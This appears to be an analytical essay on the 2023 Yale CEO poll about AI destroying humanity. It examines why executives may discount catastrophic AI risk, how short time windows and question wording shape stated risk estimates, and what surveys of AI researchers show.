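# Why executives may discount catastrophic AI risk: incentives, time horizons and the five-to-ten-year question

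## The 2023 Yale poll and what it means to discount a risk

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI does harm on the scale of a whole society, up to human extinction. In June 2023 the Yale School of Management asked chief executives at an online summit about the risk of extinction, and 119 answered. Eight percent said AI could destroy humanity in five years, and 34% said ten. The remaining 58% said this could never happen and they were "not worried". Egan reported the figures in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* for CNN, which obtained them exclusively from Yale.

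OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, and investors were putting large sums into AI start-ups. A few weeks before the summit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Top executives from Google and Microsoft had also signed it, as had Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had left Google in order to speak freely. Most of the executives in Yale's poll, who were largely customers of the companies selling AI, still said the technology could never kill everyone.

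The executives may have judged the risk correctly, or some may have been thinking of dates beyond the ten years in the question. Chief executives also tend to plan only a few years ahead, and they have rivals who will adopt AI whatever they do. Most of the loss in a catastrophe would fall on other people, and it is pleasant to believe that a profitable technology is safe. These explanations can all be true at once, but they don't all explain the same thing, because "discounting a risk" can mean at least four things. It helps to know first what the poll measured and who answered it.

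### Who answered

Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor who runs Yale's Chief Executive Leadership Institute, hosted the summit. A law firm's notice about one of the speakers, *Katherine Forrest Discusses Potential Guardrails for the Use of Generative AI*, gives the date as June 12 and describes the summit as invitation-only. Sonnenfeld and Tian (2023), in *Speculative headlines about artificial intelligence are missing the point*, wrote that 200 top chief executives attended, while *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future*, in the trade magazine Chief Executive, reported more than 250 leaders from business, media, government, academia and entertainment. If 200 chief executives were on the call, about four in ten did not answer the question.

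Sonnenfeld polls his audiences during his events. Spark's *The go-to guy for CEOs* describes a later, off-the-record summit in December 2024. Over seven hours, he showed film clips and company data, called on people by name, and asked questions that the audience answered immediately on devices at their seats. He presented the results on television the next day. The 2023 event took place online, so the polling must have worked differently, but the respondents were probably still giving quick answers in the middle of a discussion rather than considered forecasts.

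A sample of 119 is also small. For a percentage near one half, it gives a 95% margin of error of about 9 points (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/119)). Even if Yale had drawn its names at random from all the country's chief executives, the 58% would have been compatible with a true figure from about 49% to 67%. The 8% who answered "five years" were nine or ten people.

Yale did not choose the respondents at random, and the formula does not account for this. Sonnenfeld invited them, and they chose to attend an event on the "threats, hopes and hype" of AI and then to answer the poll. The direction of any resulting bias is hard to guess, since executives who are frightened of AI and executives who are excited about it both have a reason to attend. The 58% is therefore weak evidence about chief executives in general.

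The poll is weaker still as evidence about the companies that build AI. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. A *user company* buys or applies AI but trains no frontier models. The respondents whom Egan identified run user companies, namely Walmart, Coca-Cola, Xerox and Zoom. The participants whom Sonnenfeld and Tian quoted also came from user companies. They represented an insurer, a furniture maker, a timber company, an oil refiner and a chain of bakery-cafés, and talked about pricing policies, detecting fraud and managing forests. Altman is the one known exception among those present. *Yale CEO Summit June 2023* (2023), by a blogger who had been to two earlier summits, lists him as a participant. There is no record of whether he answered the poll, but his answer would have moved the result by less than one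 percentage point.

The distinction matters because the two groups make different decisions. The head of Walmart decides whether to automate a distribution centre, and humanity's odds of survival are about the same either way. (Walmart's purchases help pay for the next model, but so do those of many other customers.) The head of OpenAI decides which model to train, how to test it and when to release it. If both believe that AI could destroy humanity and neither changes how their company runs, the head of Walmart may have sensibly concluded that nothing they could do would help. Inaction is harder to explain for the head of OpenAI, whose decisions affect the risk more directly.

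### The 42% who did not say "never"

Headlines focused on the 42% of chief executives who said that AI could destroy humanity. CNN's headline used the word "could". Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, described the executives as afraid. Gizmodo's *42% of CEOs Think AI Will Destroy Humanity* changed "could" to "will", which is a different claim. A person who puts the chance at one in a thousand can truthfully say that AI could destroy humanity within ten years, and so can a person who puts it at one in two. As far as the published accounts show, nobody asked the executives for a probability.

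Still, 42% of the respondents, some 50 people who run sizeable companies, at least admitted the possibility. Most of them have no professional interest in AI safety, and they could have chosen an answer that dismissed the risk entirely. Any account of why executives discount the risk has to allow for this large minority.

Sonnenfeld seems to have had mixed feelings about the results. He told Egan that they were "pretty dark and alarming", but two weeks later he and three co-authors complained in *True believers, profiteers, and curious creators* (Sonnenfeld, Romer and colleagues, 2023) that the press had focused on the 42% and neglected the executives' more nuanced views. Their complaint has some merit, although the press got the number from Yale. Among the results that had drawn less attention, a majority of the executives did not think generative AI would be more transformative than the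 internet, the automobile or refrigeration, and 71% thought their own businesses were investing too little in AI.

The poll is also dated. In September 2026, 93% of respondents at another Yale meeting rejected President Trump's claim that the catastrophic danger of AI is a hoax, according to jabarpos.id's *Ancaman AI Bukan Hoaks Ini Kata Bos Besar*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report.

### Two accounts of a second question

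Yale asked executives at the same summit another question about danger, and the two published accounts of it conflict. According to Egan, 42% said that the potential catastrophe of AI is overstated and 58% said that it is not. According to Chief Executive, they were asked whether AI could have catastrophic implications, and 42% said yes and 58% said no. The majority therefore thought the warnings were fair if Egan is right, but rejected them if the magazine is right.

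Neither account prints the full question. Egan's version looks somewhat more likely, because both accounts agree that the poll also asked whether the *opportunity* of AI is overstated (87% said no), and a companion question about catastrophe would naturally take the same form. Someone could also easily misremember a "yes" to "is the catastrophe overstated?" as a "yes" to the catastrophe itself. But this is a guess about how a mistake might have happened, and only Yale's own record of the question could settle it.

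If Egan's version is correct and the same 119 people answered both questions, then 58% said that AI could never destroy humanity and 58% said that the potential catastrophe is not overstated. At least 16% of them (58 + 58 − 100) must therefore have given both answers.

Asked when AI could destroy humanity, 69 people said "never" and 50 said five or ten years. Sixty-nine people also said "not overstated". Even if all 50 who thought AI could destroy humanity were among them, the other 19 must have said "never". So between 19 and 69 people said both "never" and "not overstated". In the magazine's version, there may have been no such people, since the same 69 could have said "no" to catastrophe and "never" to the end of humanity.

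Those 19 people said that they are not worried, that AI could never destroy humanity, and that talk of catastrophe is not overblown. These answers can be consistent, because a catastrophe need not cause extinction. Futurism took "destroy humanity" in the poll to mean that AI could "quite literally destroy our species", and an executive who read the question the same way could answer "never" while expecting AI to do terrible damage to jobs, elections or power grids. It is also possible that some of the 19 were just clicking quickly.

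Prominent people hold roughly that view. Sonnenfeld and colleagues described a group that worries about AI's effect on society. They included the economist Lawrence Summers and the biographer Walter Isaacson, who fear a historic upheaval in professional work, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who fears lower wages and more inequality. They wrote that people in this group consider the idea that AI will drive humans to extinction absurd and a distraction from the real harms. So the 58% who answered "never" were rejecting the extreme case. On Egan's version, the poll doesn't show how many of them also thought AI posed no catastrophic risk short of extinction.

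### Four ways to discount a risk

Discounting a risk means giving it little weight. A person can do that in what they believe, care about, decide or say in public.

The simplest way to discount a catastrophe is to give it a low credence, meaning to think it very improbable. Yann LeCun, who in 2023 was chief AI scientist at Meta, is a clear example from inside a frontier developer. In the week of the Yale summit, Taylor reported, he called the idea that AI poses a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". He agreed that machines would one day outsmart people, but said that this would take many years, that AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and that people who found a system unsafe would not build it. He compared the worry to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Whether or not these arguments are good, someone who accepts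 them can consistently carry on building AI.

Executives at companies that use AI may think catastrophe is unlikely simply because they see AI as one more business technology. That would fit with the majority's ranking of AI as no higher than the internet or the automobile. It would also fit with *CEO Confidence Tumbled in Q2 2026* (2026), a May 2026 survey of 141 chief executives by The Conference Board, a business research group. In that survey, 56% expected AI to have only a moderate impact on their industry. Executives who expect a moderate impact probably don't expect AI to cause human extinction, but this is an inference, because the survey did not ask about catastrophe.

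A chief executive might think there is a one in ten chance that AI causes a catastrophe around 2045, yet give that risk little weight because it is far away. Suppose she retires in 2029, her company's strategy runs to 2030, and she considers anything after that someone else's responsibility. The probability she assigns is not low, and she might even agree with Hinton about the facts. More evidence that the risk is real would not make her give it more weight.

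An executive can believe in a risk and care about it, yet still discount it by leaving it out of decisions. In a 1954 remark that Sonnenfeld and colleagues quote, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer described the people who built the atomic bomb as solving a "technically sweet" problem first and debating its uses only after the solution worked.

There is a hint of the same thing in the Yale figures. If the same people answered both questions, at least 13% of them must have thought both that AI could destroy humanity within ten years, as 42% did, and that their businesses were underinvesting in it, as 71% did. Holding both views needn't be damning for the head of a user company because, as explained above, one firm's restraint would change almost nothing. Such firms put more ordinary matters on the agenda. In The Conference Board's *CEOs Start 2026 on Edge, Citing Uncertainty as Top Threat* (2026),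 a survey of more than 750 chief executives, the most common top priority for AI was measuring the return on it, which 46% of the American executives chose. This is evidence about what gets management's attention, but not about what executives believe about extinction.

**Public understatement.** An executive may take a risk seriously in private and play it down in front of other people. The best example from Sonnenfeld's meetings is about tariffs. At his Washington forum in September 2025, 71% of the executives said in an anonymous poll that the White House's tariffs had hurt their business. When he asked individuals directly about the president's policies, many praised the president and most demurred when pressed for details, according to Chief Executive magazine. Axios' *Most CEOs say Trump policy has harmed their businesses, new survey finds* (2025) attributed the public silence to fear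 of retribution. None of this was about AI, but it shows that executives like these, at events like this, can give one answer anonymously and another under their own name.

Frontier developers, however, may have a motive to *overstate* the risk. Sonnenfeld and colleagues noted that talk of extinction draws attention to a company's product, makes it sound powerful and attracts investment, and they wondered whether Altman's warnings were sincere. They did not show that the warnings were insincere. But leaders of frontier developers could publicly overstate or understate the risk they believe exists, so what they concede in public is not necessarily the least they believe.

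Sonnenfeld sorted the participants in the debate in his own way, into five camps. In CNN's account and in the longer essay with his colleagues they are:

- *euphoric true believers*, who see only the good in the technology, and among whom the essay puts LeCun;
- *commercial profiteers*, who want to cash in and who, as he told Egan, "don't know what they're doing, but they're racing into it";
- *curious creators*, who are absorbed in what AI can do, and whom he compared to Oppenheimer before the bomb;
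- *alarmist activists*, who warn of disaster, Hinton and Altman among them;
- *global governistas*, who want international rules.

The camps are a commentator's rough categories, and Yale did not publish how many of the 119 respondents belonged to each. Egan presents them as types of business leader, but the essay's examples are mostly scientists, investors and politicians. The camps match the four senses of discounting only partly. The true believers have low credence in the risk. The profiteers and the creators mostly leave it out of their decisions, whatever they believe about it. Many of the governistas discount only extinction. No camp covers executives who believe the warnings but are thinking only about the next three years, and such executives may be quite common.

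The answer that 58% chose in June 2023 combined a belief ("never") with a feeling ("not worried"), so the results could group together people with different views. An executive who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million would choose it. The woman who fears a catastrophe in 2045, after she has retired, quite possibly would too, because "not worried" fits her view and neither five years nor ten does. An executive with private doubts might also choose it if he expected to see the totals on television, although he had less reason to pretend than if his name were attached.

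The poll does not measure whether executives leave the risk out of their decisions. A chief executive could answer "ten years", and so be counted in the 42%, yet in practice give the risk no more weight than a colleague who answered "never" and approved the same AI budget.

What might change the minds of the 58% depends on which of these people they were. New evidence of danger could sway the executive who thinks the chance is one in a million, but it would have little effect on the one who already expects a catastrophe in 2045. Neither published account of the poll includes an answer between "ten years" and "never", which is where hers would fall.

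## What a five-to-ten-year window does to an answer

A person can tell one pollster that AI worries them and another that it doesn't, without changing their mind, if the pollsters ask about different numbers of years. Risk adds up over time, so a short *time window* (the period a question covers) includes only part of the risk a person believes in. The size of that part depends on when they expect the danger to come.

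### Ten percent over 75 years

The arithmetic is simplest for a danger that is equally likely to strike in any year. Its *hazard rate*, h, is the chance that it happens in a given year, provided it has not happened before. Humanity gets through one year with probability 1 − h, and through T years with probability (1 − h)^T. The chance that the event happens at some point in those T years is the remainder:

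P(T) = 1 − (1 − h)^T

If a chief executive puts the probability of human extinction from AI over the next 75 years at 10%, a constant hazard rate would be about 0.14% a year. The probability would then be about 1.4% over ten years, or 1 − 0.9^(10/75), and about 0.7% over five.

Suppose she starts to worry about extinction once the chance reaches 5%. She will say she is worried if asked about the next 75 years but not if asked about the next ten, because her estimate of the risk doesn't pass 5% until the window reaches about 37 years. Someone with the same threshold would have to be very pessimistic to report worry over a shorter window, putting the 75-year risk at 32% or more to worry about the next ten years and at 54% or more to worry about the next five.

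A careful executive, though, would lower the threshold for a shorter window. If a 5% risk over 75 years is too much, then the same yearly rate is also too much over ten years, when it adds up to only 0.7%. Her own ten-year figure is twice that, so she should be worried both times. The example therefore only works for people who apply the same threshold to both questions, and it takes experiments to find out how common they are.

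### When the danger has a date

A constant rate suits asteroids better than AI. An asteroid is about as likely to hit next year as in 2070, but AI can't destroy humanity until somebody builds a system capable of it. The hazard rate is close to zero until then and may jump afterwards. The formula therefore needs a separate rate for each year:

P(T) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T)

Two executives might both put the total risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, spread evenly over the ten years after dangerous systems appear. If one expects those systems in two years, eight of his ten percentage points fall within a ten-year window and three within a five-year window. If the other expects them around 2050, none of her risk falls within either window. They agree about how dangerous AI is, but their answers to a ten-year question would make him look worried and her look calm.

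Most people are unsure of the date. If extinction from AI requires dangerous systems, their answer is a product of two beliefs:

chance of extinction in the window = chance that dangerous systems arrive in the window × chance of extinction in the window if they do

Someone who thinks powerful AI has an 80% chance of arriving within the window, and a 10% chance of causing extinction if it does, will answer 8%. Someone who reverses those two probabilities will give the same answer. The first person thinks powerful AI is near and probably survivable, while the second thinks it is remote and probably fatal. News that AI is progressing faster than expected could multiply the second person's answer several times but would barely change the first person's. An executive who answers 0.1% might likewise think that AI is harmless or only that it is developing slowly.

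### How far apart the forecasts of 2026 are

Informed people disagree considerably about timing, which makes this problem more serious. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) about artificial general intelligence (AGI). A system counted as AGI only if it outperformed a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047.

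Other forecasters expect dramatic change much sooner. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for their work. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. Three months earlier, their medians were late 2029 and early 2032. In August the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again and explained that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. An automated coder is a lesser achievement than AGI, so part of the roughly twenty-year gap between the two groups comes from their definitions.

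Leaders of frontier developers have also changed their AGI forecasts. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI could arrive in two to three years. In December 2025 he had said five to ten, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Anyone who adopted his dates and kept the same view of the danger would, in under a year, have moved much of the risk from the second half of a ten-year window to the first. The size of the shift is uncertain because his earlier figures vary between outlets, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Hassabis has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously.

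Some of the disagreement is about what counts as AGI. Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online in October 2026, and 22% said that AGI already exists while 4% said that nobody can build it, as Playtech reported in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). But experts also disagree widely about clearly defined events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey about whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave it an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it 30%.

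These gaps are large enough to determine whether someone worries. This example uses AGI as a rough stand-in for "dangerous systems" and assumes a 10% chance of extinction after it arrives. The institute's expert forecasts imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (80% × 25%, a rough estimate because it multiplies two medians), so the risk of extinction by 2039 is at most 2%. Shane Legg, another co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, Inc. Russia reported in November 2026. With his figure, the risk from systems built by 2028 is up to 6.5%. An executive who worries only about risks above 5% could worry or not depending only on which forecast she had read, although Legg may well have been using an easier standard for AGI.

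Timing therefore justifies a lack of concern better for some executives than for others. The head of a user company who expects AI to improve slowly can truthfully say that the next ten years don't worry them, even if they think the technology will be deadly in the long run. The head of a frontier developer who expects AGI by 2029 can't give the same reason, because most of the dangerous period would then fall within those ten years. To assign a low ten-year risk, they must believe that AGI will probably be safe, at least in its first years. As far as anyone knows, nearly all the people who answered Yale's poll ran user companies, so beliefs about timing could account for many of the 58%, though nobody asked them when they expected powerful AI.

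### No answer for year 25

An executive who expects the danger in 25 years fits none of Yale's three answers. She may answer "never", but she may instead pick "ten years" because she believes in the danger and that is the latest date available, or she may skip the question.

The survey had no option for people who expected the danger more than ten years out, and a few such respondents could change its main result. Of the 119 respondents, 69 chose "never". If ten of them actually expected the danger after 2033, fewer than half of all respondents truly meant "never". Suppose 24 of the 119, about a fifth, expected it after 2033. If all 24 chose "never", then only 45 people (38%) really ruled extinction out. If all 24 chose "ten years", then only 26 people (22%) really thought it could come by 2033. The missing option could have inflated either answer, and nobody can tell which without the respondents'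 own dates.

The answers are also ambiguous about what happens in ten years. In Egan's account, 42% of the executives said that AI "has the potential to destroy humanity" five to ten years from now. They may have meant that AI could destroy humanity by then, or that it will by then be powerful enough to do so, whether or not it ever does. Nuclear weapons have had a comparable potential for decades, and a person can believe this and still think a nuclear war next year is very unlikely.

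### "Could" and "will"

"Will" sets a standard of its own, since someone who says that AI will destroy humanity must think it more likely than not. "Could" leaves the standard to the respondent. The executive who puts extinction at 10% over 75 years, with a constant hazard rate, can honestly give almost any answer:

| What she takes "could" to require | When her risk reaches that level | Her answer |
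|---|---|---|
| Any chance at all | In the first year | Five years |
| At least 1% | After about 7 years | Ten years |
| At least 5% | After about 37 years | No answer fits |
| More likely than not | After about 490 years | "Never" comes closest |

Her belief is the same in every row. Two executives with identical credences can therefore land on opposite sides of the 42/58 split.

Taken literally, "never" is an extreme answer to a question about what could happen, because it means zero risk in every future year. Few people would insist on that if pressed. Many of the 58% probably meant something closer to "this isn't a realistic prospect", and they could believe that and still put the chance at one in a thousand or even one in a hundred.

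Cybernews asked its researchers how plausible it is that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech, 30% said "very", 33% "somewhat" and 8% "not at all". This graded scale is more informative than a choice between a date and "never", but it doesn't show what probability each researcher had in mind, since "somewhat plausible" might mean 2% to one and 40% to another.

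### How the list of answers pulls on a belief

The way a question divides up the possible answers can also change the probability a person gives, an effect psychologists call *partition dependence*. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, proposed that people start from an "ignorance prior", which gives every listed possibility an equal probability. They then adjust towards what they believe, but not far enough, so their stated probabilities end up too close to an even split.

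For example, people who know nothing about next week's forecast tend to start from different probabilities that Sunday will be the hottest day, depending on how they are asked. If the question is "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day?", they think of two outcomes, yes and no, and start from one half. If the question is "Which day will be the hottest?", they think of seven days and start from one seventh.

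In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated several experiments of this kind from 2003 with 603 American participants. In one, people read part of a recommendation letter and judged a job candidate's chances. The median answer in 2003 was 40% when the wording suggested two outcomes and 23% when it suggested one candidate among several. Ding and Feldman found a weaker effect in this task and most of the others, but no consistent effect when people chose whether to take a gamble.

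In Fox and Clemen's studies, the bias shrank as people knew more about the subject, but even top experts in decision analysis showed it. Chief executives giving quick answers about human extinction are probably near the low end of that range of knowledge. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) focused on online and workbook surveys in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*. They modelled a stated probability as a weighted average of the person's real belief, the pull of the partition and the pull of answers to earlier questions.

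A simplified version of that model shows how the list of answers might change the stated probability. Suppose an executive really puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 5%, and an even split across the listed answers gets a quarter of the weight (a figure chosen only for illustration). Two of Yale's three answers fall inside the ten-year window, so the even split gives the window 67%, and the stated probability is 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 67%, or about 20%. With two answers, "within ten years" and "not within ten years", it is about 16%. With one answer inside the window and four outside it, such as 10 to 25 years, 25 to 50 years, later and never, it is about 9%.

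So if partition dependence affected the poll at all, it most likely made the executives look more concerned than they were, and therefore doesn't help explain why 58% said "never". This inference is loose because Yale asked the executives to pick an answer rather than state probabilities, and the replication found better support for an effect on stated probabilities than on choices.

### The case for asking about a short window

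Short windows also have advantages, mainly that people soon find out whether they were right. In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task, measured in human working time, that the best AI model would complete 80% of the time at the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median prediction was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR, which runs the test, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts could see almost immediately that their predictions were probably too low.

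The pattern seems to be general. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared a range of forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. An executive who was calm in 2023 because powerful AI seemed decades away now has a reason to reconsider, based on forecasts short-term enough to check.

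Extinction forecasts don't benefit in the same way. Humanity still being here in 2033 is what an executive who put the risk at 1% would expect, as would one who put it at 0.001%, and if humanity is gone, nobody will be left to check the forecasts. Short windows work well for testing beliefs about progress, which is one of the two factors in the product, but they provide little evidence about whether a low estimate of the danger was right.

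A five-to-ten-year window also has the advantage of roughly matching the period in which today's leaders make their decisions. The head of a frontier developer will decide within that time which models to train and release, and a question about 2080 may seem irrelevant to those choices. But a system released in year four might cause a catastrophe in year fifteen, and a ten-year question would leave that risk out. It makes more sense to ask about the long-term consequences of decisions made in the next five to ten years.

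### A better set of questions

An improved survey would ask about danger, timing and thresholds separately. For a poll at the end of 2026, it might run as follows:

1. *What is the probability that AI causes human extinction by the end of 2031? By 2036? By 2051? By 2101?* The four answers show when a person expects the risk to build up. The executive who expects the danger in year 25 can finally say so, with very low figures for the first two dates and higher ones later.
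2. *What is the probability, by the same dates, that AI causes the death of at least a tenth of humanity but not extinction?* This separates people who reject only the extreme case from people who think AI poses little catastrophic risk of any kind.
3. *What is the probability, by the same dates, that AI exists which outperforms leading professionals at nearly all non-physical work?* This measures beliefs about timing alone.
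4. *If such AI first exists in 2030, what is the probability that it causes human extinction within twenty years? What if it first exists in 2050?* This measures beliefs about danger alone. The difference between the two answers shows how much safety a person expects from twenty more years of preparation.
5. *How high would the probability of extinction over the next ten years have to be before your company changed a decision because of it?* This reveals the threshold that "could" and "worried" hide.
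6. *Does your company train frontier models, and has it changed any decision in the past year because of this risk?* This separates frontier developers from user companies, and identifies executives who believe in the risk but leave it out of their decisions.

The fourth question has a precedent in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, for which the Forecasting Research Institute asked for predictions under different assumptions about AI progress by 2030. Its experts expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. People can evidently reason about what AI would do without first agreeing on when it will arrive.

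Asking several questions also lets the pollster check whether the answers are consistent. Suppose an executive sees a 60% chance of very capable AI by 2036 and, if it is built by then, a 10% chance that it causes extinction before that date. Her estimate of the chance of extinction by 2036 should be at least 6%. If she wrote 0.5%, her answers are inconsistent, and with only one question the pollster would have recorded whichever number came to mind first. Because earlier answers can influence later ones, the pollster should also vary the order of the questions between respondents.

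Six questions with several dates each are a lot for a live event. Some executives have never estimated the probability of extinction, so their figures would be guesses, even if given to a decimal place. A host with time for only one question could improve on Yale's by asking for two figures, the probability of extinction by 2036 and by 2101. Someone who answers 0% and 15% has a very different view of the risk from someone who answers 0% and 0%, but both might have chosen "never" in June 2023.

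## Studies of how wording and time frame change risk estimates

A pollster can test how much a question's wording matters by giving each of two versions to a random half of the respondents. If the two halves' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording made the difference. Researchers have run several such experiments on questions about AI, and a few on other dangers. None of the experiments below surveyed chief executives. Most participants were AI researchers, who know more about the technology than the people in Yale's poll and had more time to answer.

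### Asking for a date or for a probability

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed authors from leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey was the largest, with 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports its results. The survey's main question about timing was when *high-level machine intelligence* would exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

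Half of the respondents got a *fixed-years framing*. They gave the probability that such machines would be feasible by each of three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. The other half got a *fixed-probabilities framing*. They gave the number of years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. A person with a settled view should give consistent estimates under both framings.

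The respondents gave different answers under the two framings. When they were asked for the probability by fixed years, the date at which machines had a 50% chance of reaching this level was 34 years away, compared with 17 years when they were asked for the year matching a fixed probability. Assuming a constant hazard rate, these answers imply a chance of about 18% and 34%, respectively, within ten years, so the framing alone nearly doubles the ten-year probability.

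Grace and her co-authors had seen the same pattern in 2016 and 2022. Zhang and colleagues (2022) also found it in *Forecasting AI Progress*, with fixed probabilities giving timelines 57% shorter. Nobody knows which framing is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted the two equally in a combined forecast of 2047. The exact size of the gap also depends partly on how the analysts fitted a curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) pointed out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls.

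The effect doesn't appear in every study. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024, asking when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it would perceive and feel things. It also fixed the date for some people and the probability for others, but the median forecast did not differ significantly between the two framings (p = 0.88). The effect may depend on the subject or on details of the design. For example, people given fixed probabilities could not answer "never".

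Dreksler and her co-authors asked a separate question about the probability that AI will never have subjective experience. The median researcher said 10%, and the median member of the public said 25%. The executives Yale surveyed could only choose "never" or reject it.

Yale's question was a hybrid, because it asked executives for a date but offered only two. If naming dates affected executives as it affected AI researchers, it would have made the danger seem further off and moved some of them from "ten years" to "never". This is a guess, because the experiments concerned the arrival of a technology and Yale asked about the end of humanity.

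An even bigger gap opened up when AI Impacts changed "tasks" to "occupations". Some respondents in 2023 were asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their answers put the 50% date at 2116, which is 69 years later than the date for every task. This is odd, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues did not know the reason and offered several candidates:

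- The question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking about examples may have made full automation seem harder.
- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Some people may have pictured companies actually replacing their workers, although the question asked only whether machines could do the work.

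Executives spend much of their time thinking about jobs and how slowly organisations change. If they think about AI in those terms, they will probably expect powerful systems much later than someone who thinks about tasks, so a question about the next ten years will seem less alarming.

### Extinction with and without a 100-year limit

The 2023 survey also included the most direct test of whether a time window changes estimates of extreme risk. AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

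| Cause and time limit in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers.

Adding the 100-year limit left the median unchanged and lowered the mean by 1.8 percentage points. The 95% margin of error on that difference is about 2.1 points either way because the answers varied widely, so the true difference could be zero.

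A 100-year limit should change a careful respondent's estimate very little, because a century is a long time in AI. The 2023 forecasts put the chance that high-level machine intelligence would be feasible at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. A constant hazard rate of about 2.9% a year roughly fits both figures and implies a 94% chance within 100 years. If extinction or disempowerment comes soon after such machines or doesn't come at all, the limit should lower the mean estimate from 16.2% to about 15.3%. The survey's result is compatible with this, so it doesn't show that time windows hardly matter.

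The result is equally compatible with respondents having ignored the time limit. A person who glances at the question, thinks "unlikely but possible" and types 5% would give the same answer for any time frame.

A ten-year version of the question would separate these two kinds of respondent, but AI Impacts did not ask one. The same hazard rate implies a 25% chance of high-level machine intelligence within ten years, so the careful respondents should give a mean of about 4%, while the inattentive ones should still give about 16%.

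How to interpret the Yale poll depends heavily on which kind of respondent is more common. If executives adjust for the window as carefully as this, the short window could explain much of their apparent calm. If they ignore it, the 58% would have said "never" to almost any window, and something else must explain their answer.

The third version of the question produced a larger effect. It described extinction caused by humans losing control of advanced AI, which is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it should have received a lower probability than the first version. Instead, its mean was 3.2 points higher, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points. The gap was 4.8 points in the 2022 survey, which had far fewer respondents. A specific story about how things go wrong seems to make the outcome easier to imagine, even though each added detail can only make it less probable.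 Yale's executives heard only that AI might "destroy humanity", and a question that described how this could happen might well have drawn fewer answers of "never".

AI Impacts published its latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. The median answer to the question without a time limit had doubled to 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People like round numbers, so when close to half of a group says 10% or more, a few changed answers are enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. The date for high-level machine intelligence had moved up to 2042, and the date for all occupations to 2098, 56 years later.

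Portfolio also reported a warning that the sample probably contains too few researchers from frontier developers, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey. Even the best surveys of AI researchers are therefore weaker evidence of views at OpenAI or Anthropic than of views at universities.

### One car trip and a lifetime of driving

The best-known experiment comparing short and long time frames is about seat belts. *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) starts from the low risk of a single car trip. At the time, about one trip in 3.5 million ended in a death, and about one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. But over a lifetime of driving, which might include 40,000 trips, an American had about a 1% chance of dying in a crash and about a one in three chance of at least one disabling injury.

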